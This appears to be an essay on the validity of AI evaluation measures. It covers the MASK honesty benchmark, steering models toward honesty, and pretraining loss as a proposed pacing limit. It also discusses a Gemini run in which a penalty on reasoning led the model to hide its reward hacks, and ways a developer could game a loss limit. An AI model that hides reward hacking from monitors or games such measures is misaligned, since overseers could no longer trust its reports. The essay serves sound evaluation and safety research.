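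Ren and colleagues defend the mixture because some categories test lies told to a user and others test output that could deceive someone else. They also show that no category accounts for a disproportionate share of the lies. But that result is averaged over models, so it doesn't show whether the models that write disinformation most readily are also the ones that mislead customers. Researchers could find out by correlating the category scores across models. Adding a test of over-refusal would show whether MASK partly measures strictness.

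### Lies that the comparison misses

MASK checks one proposition per item, so a model can lie about something else without losing a point. In another item that Smith and colleagues examined, the model works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admitted a minor pest issue but invented reassuring details, saying that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with them. MASK counted the answer as honest because the proposition was only about what the staff knew.

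Smith and colleagues had a language model grade whole conversations and found that it often disagreed with MASK's labels. When they read examples themselves, they often agreed with the grader. Ren and colleagues had checked MASK's pipeline by labelling 150 examples by hand, and its final verdicts matched the hand labels 86.4% of the time. But that check tests only whether the judge applies the rule correctly, so it would not reveal a problem with the rule itself, such as the one in the church example.

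Smith and colleagues think the benchmark's failure to catch some lies matters less for comparing models than for labelling individual answers, because differences between models should still be visible. That is true if the benchmark misses a similar share of every model's lies. But a more skilful model might admit the main fact and mislead the user about the rest, which would raise its score without making it more honest.

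A different method gives MASK some support. Ren and colleagues used each model's choices between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, to estimate how much it values honesty. Models that valued honesty more lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52, and somewhat stronger when they excluded items where a model had no belief. The choices don't involve playing a part, so role-playing can't explain the agreement. However, they are still stated preferences, which often predict models' behaviour poorly.

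### Steering models toward honesty

If MASK measures honesty, making a model more honest should raise its score. One way to try this is activation steering, which Vennemeyer and colleagues used on sycophantic agreement and praise. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) derives its steering direction from 50 situations unrelated to MASK's items. In each, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and was prompted either to admit it or to deflect. The direction separates the model's activations in the two cases.

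They then applied the direction to Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first moves all activations by the same amount. The second moves only activations on the dishonest side of the boundary, to a fixed target. The third moves those same activations in proportion to their distance from the boundary.

| Method | MASK honesty score | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same push for all | 77.1% | about 69% |
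| Move to a target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Proportional correction | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The largest gain came with a loss of 16 points on MMLU. A damaged model may contradict itself more or fail to take a clear position, and either raises its MASK score. The unsteered score is close to the 55.1% implied by the first paper's lying rate for this model, but only 24.7% of the model's answers in that paper were explicitly honest. So the score here evidently counts evasions as successes. The proportional correction is better evidence, because it cut the lying rate by nearly half and lowered the MMLU score by only about three points.

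The gains were largest when the model had to report a well-known fact or one from its prompt, and smaller in categories such as made-up statistics. The training situations also involved reporting a known fact, about an earlier mistake, so the direction may have transferred best to similar items. Or the categories may depend on different tendencies, which a single score would hide.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven smaller models. The models' scores without steering are close to the first paper's rates of explicitly honest answers, so evasion probably can't account for the gains. Spreading the steering over many layers raised Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0% and Mistral 7B from 18.9% to 32.9%. Steering at a single layer raised Mistral to 40.7% but lowered two of the three Qwen models by about 2.5 points each. Góral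 and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on all of it, which makes the gains look slightly too large.

An intervention in the opposite direction also had the expected effect. Herbster and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which also made it behave badly on unrelated tasks. It scored 46.2% on MASK, compared with 56.3% for the reference model.

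MASK therefore responds to changes that ought to affect honesty. But Herbster and colleagues derived their steering direction from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to be truthful or to deflect. Steering away from deflection could make a model more honest, or it could make the model less willing to follow instructions to deceive. Researchers could distinguish these effects by steering models in situations where nobody asks them to lie but they have their own reason to do so.

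### Deception in a game

To have predictive validity, MASK scores would have to predict what models do elsewhere. In August 2026, Ahn, Kim and colleagues made an exploratory comparison, in *Lies We Can See*, between MASK scores and how models played the game *Among Us*, which they rebuilt in Minecraft. Two impostors try to kill six crewmates without being identified, and the players discuss their suspicions in meetings. Twelve models each played 96 matches as the impostors.

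If honest models are poor deceivers, those with higher MASK scores should win less often as impostors. The correlation between MASK score and impostor win rate was −0.163 (p = 0.612), and Ahn and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45. Detecting a true correlation of −0.163 would take about 290 independent models.

Winning mainly measures ability, so more matches or models wouldn't fix the comparison. Models that won often as impostors also won often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), whose job is to finish tasks and catch liars. An honest model might also lie freely in a game whose rules call for it, as honest people do in poker. Counting how often each model makes false statements when it could stay silent would come closer to measuring its propensity to lie.

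Herbster and colleagues instead changed the models, in a text version of the same game. When they steered the impostors toward honesty, the crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the proportional correction. They attribute this to honesty because they found that steering did no measurable damage to ability, but their MMLU results contradict that for the target method. The 80% result is more convincing, and suggests that steering that raises MASK scores also affects deception elsewhere. It doesn't show that MASK can predict which of two unmodified models will deceive more.

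### The missing forecast

The evidence so far doesn't show that a model that scores 90 will tell its users fewer lies than one that scores 60. This matters because developers have begun to rely on the score. Smith and colleagues note that xAI, which makes Grok, uses MASK in its risk management framework.

Agents that write software are good subjects for testing honesty because their logs often show what the model had learned before it reported to the user. For example, a log may show that the model saw two tests fail and then told the user that every test passed. Researchers can detect this mismatch without asking the model about its beliefs or assigning it a role. They would still have to rule out careless reading, perhaps by checking whether the model can correctly say what the log shows in a fresh conversation.

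The study would compare the rate of such false reports with MASK scores across many model families, after adjusting for capability. It should also account for how strictly each model refuses requests, since a cautious model might do well on MASK and still misreport its own work. A coding agent that hides a failed test does so without being asked, so if MASK mostly measures unwillingness to write falsehoods on request, its scores should predict these reports poorly.

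## What happens to a score when training pushes on it

A developer that relies on a score has a reason to train its models to improve it, and that training can weaken the link between the score and the construct. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. A measure of the money supply may move with inflation, but once a central bank tries to control that measure, banks and borrowers adapt and the relationship breaks down. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Every score depends partly on things other than its construct, such as style or format. Among models not trained on the test, a high score may still mostly reflect the construct. Training on the test raises the score in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve the construct.

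### Loss and perplexity

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its performance has two closely related measures:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.40. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.0, so the perplexity is about 2.7. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and an average loss of 0.9 would give a perplexity of 2.46.

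Developers rarely publish these figures for their best models. OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

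METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later rate.

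The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the first line implies for all of 2022 through 2025. Progress therefore nearly stopped after GPT-4, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, rather than continuing slowly and steadily until 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall is real but should slow when the backlog runs out. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one appears, without claiming to be certain.

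Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. A measurement that researchers had used only to follow their own progress would then help determine which models a company may train.

### High precision, disputed validity

Loss has less random error than most of the scores in earlier sections because it needs no LLM judge or sampled answers, and every token gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the test text has a million tokens, the standard error is 2 / √1,000,000, or 0.002. Tokens from the same file are related, but even if the million were equivalent to only 50,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 0.009. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is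 about 17 times that error.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI describes its test text as small, so the true error could be larger. It is also unclear whether the figures allow for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a new method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same text, a loss per token of 0.90 rises to 1.00 even if the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token avoids this problem. The tokenizer changed with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change may have hidden some earlier progress, but it can't explain the drop in 2026.

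In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and gave three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, such as working code, and can improve it greatly with almost no change in its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability developed by Ho and colleagues.

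| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

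Four OpenAI models that Kaplan picked to make a point can't show how much loss misses in general. A better estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, who studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted

expected capability index = constant + a × loss + b × release date

Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in the index. With loss held constant, the index would still have risen by 6.9 points a year (b in the equation, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half (52%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Loss is therefore informative about capability but leaves out a large part of it.

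Ivanov also tested the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that OpenAI's use of loss on code might exaggerate recent progress, because developers now train more heavily on code. Among the open models, losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is decent convergent evidence, but OpenAI's models could still differ from open ones in this respect.

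Even if loss and capability were perfectly related, a loss that falls seven times as fast wouldn't mean that ability grows seven times as fast. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal changes in loss need not be equal changes in ability. Some text is also unpredictable for any reader, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's sample would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but 13% if it were 0.30.

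Pachocki acknowledged that the floor is unknown, that loss omits later training, that different developers' figures are hard to compare, and that a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. The proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the two scientists disagree more about how much weight a limit should give loss than about what loss measures.

### How a limit would change the measure

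Researchers can learn a good deal about a model from its loss, even though pretraining does nothing except reduce it. Loss might therefore seem to be an exception to Goodhart's law. One reason it stays useful is that researchers measure it on text the model hasn't seen. A model could memorise its training text and reach a very low loss there, but its loss on new text would be noticeably higher. The other reason is that new text is so varied that the easiest way to predict it is to learn a great deal about language, code and the world.

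Until now, developers have wanted the lowest loss they could get, but under a limit they would want a capable model whose loss looked high. Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game in this way. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never writes it. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

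A less obvious distortion would be enough to get a model under a limit. Suppose the model gives a formatting token, which makes up 2% of the test text, about 1/150 of the probability it should. The loss on that token rises by ln(150), or about 5, so the average loss rises by 0.02 × 5, or 0.10. At the recent rate of progress, the model would look eight months less advanced than it is, and someone using it for mathematics might never notice.

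Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out hidden ability. They think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating. But some changes that raise loss also have ordinary uses, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, and it may be unclear whether a company made them for those uses or to cheat. They still support a limit on loss as part of a wider set of rules, because even an imperfect limit would slow development somewhat.

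The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. That shift would also make any forecast based on past data less reliable. Ivanov estimated that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, but the estimate uses data from a period when developers were free to improve both stages. If they moved their researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, capability at a fixed loss would probably rise by more than 6.9 points a year. But reinforcement learning might reach its own limits without better pretrained models to start from. We can't tell from the past correlation which effect would be larger.

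### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported that a measure lost its meaning within a single training run. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that, in this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

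Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions that usually indicate a hack became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages have different denominators. The 61% is a relative fall in the use of certain words, so it doesn't mean that the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the solutions. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features that indicate them, the figures combine as follows:

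| | Start of run | End of run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks mentioned | 89 | 80 |

By this estimate, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The use of hacking terms fell much more, perhaps because the model used fewer or milder words when it mentioned a shortcut, or because it stopped discussing shortcuts it had considered and rejected. Anyone who judged the run by searching for those terms would have thought hacking had dropped by more than half, when it had probably increased.

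The number of visible hacks is the total number of hacks multiplied by the share that the model mentions in its reasoning. While that share stays constant, the visible count rises and falls with the total. If training penalises hacks mentioned in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hacking or by no longer mentioning its hacks. As long as hacks still earn reward, hiding them preserves more reward than stopping. The share mentioned then falls, and the visible count no longer tracks the total.

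Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in hack-like solutions, since models can discover more shortcuts during ordinary training. The first run was also small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

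### Keeping a second measure out of training

Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the model's account of them. Developers can guard against such problems by choosing a second measure of the same construct before training starts and never rewarding the model for its score on that measure. In Cronbach and Meehl's coaching example, schoolwork is the second measure.

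Suppose a developer has two honesty tests, A and B. Among models trained on neither, those that score 10 points higher on A typically score 6 points higher on B. The developer then trains a model on A, and its score on A rises by 20 points. If this gain reflects the same difference in honesty that separates the other models, the model's score on B should rise by about 12 points. A rise of only 2 would mean most of the improvement was specific to A. If each score on B has a standard error of 1.5 points, the change has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is small enough to easily tell a rise of 2 from a rise of 12.

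Test B needs a different method from test A, as well as different questions. MASK's 500 private items show whether a developer has trained on the public ones, but they use the same kinds of prompts and the same scoring rule. A model that had only learned to evade such prompts would do well on both sets. Likewise, if one LLM judge grades both tests, a model trained to get high grades from that judge will score higher on both.

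A limit on loss would need a second measure that covers the finished model. Kaplan proposes measuring general capability after reinforcement learning, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each of these could also become a target if a limit depended on it, so outside auditors would need to keep some tests unpublished and replace them periodically.

A developer can also make a held-back test unreliable by using it to choose between models, even without training on it. Suppose a team produces 20 equally honest versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score on test B. If the standard error is 3 points, the winning score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, by chance alone. The team would need to retest the chosen version on new items and report that score instead.
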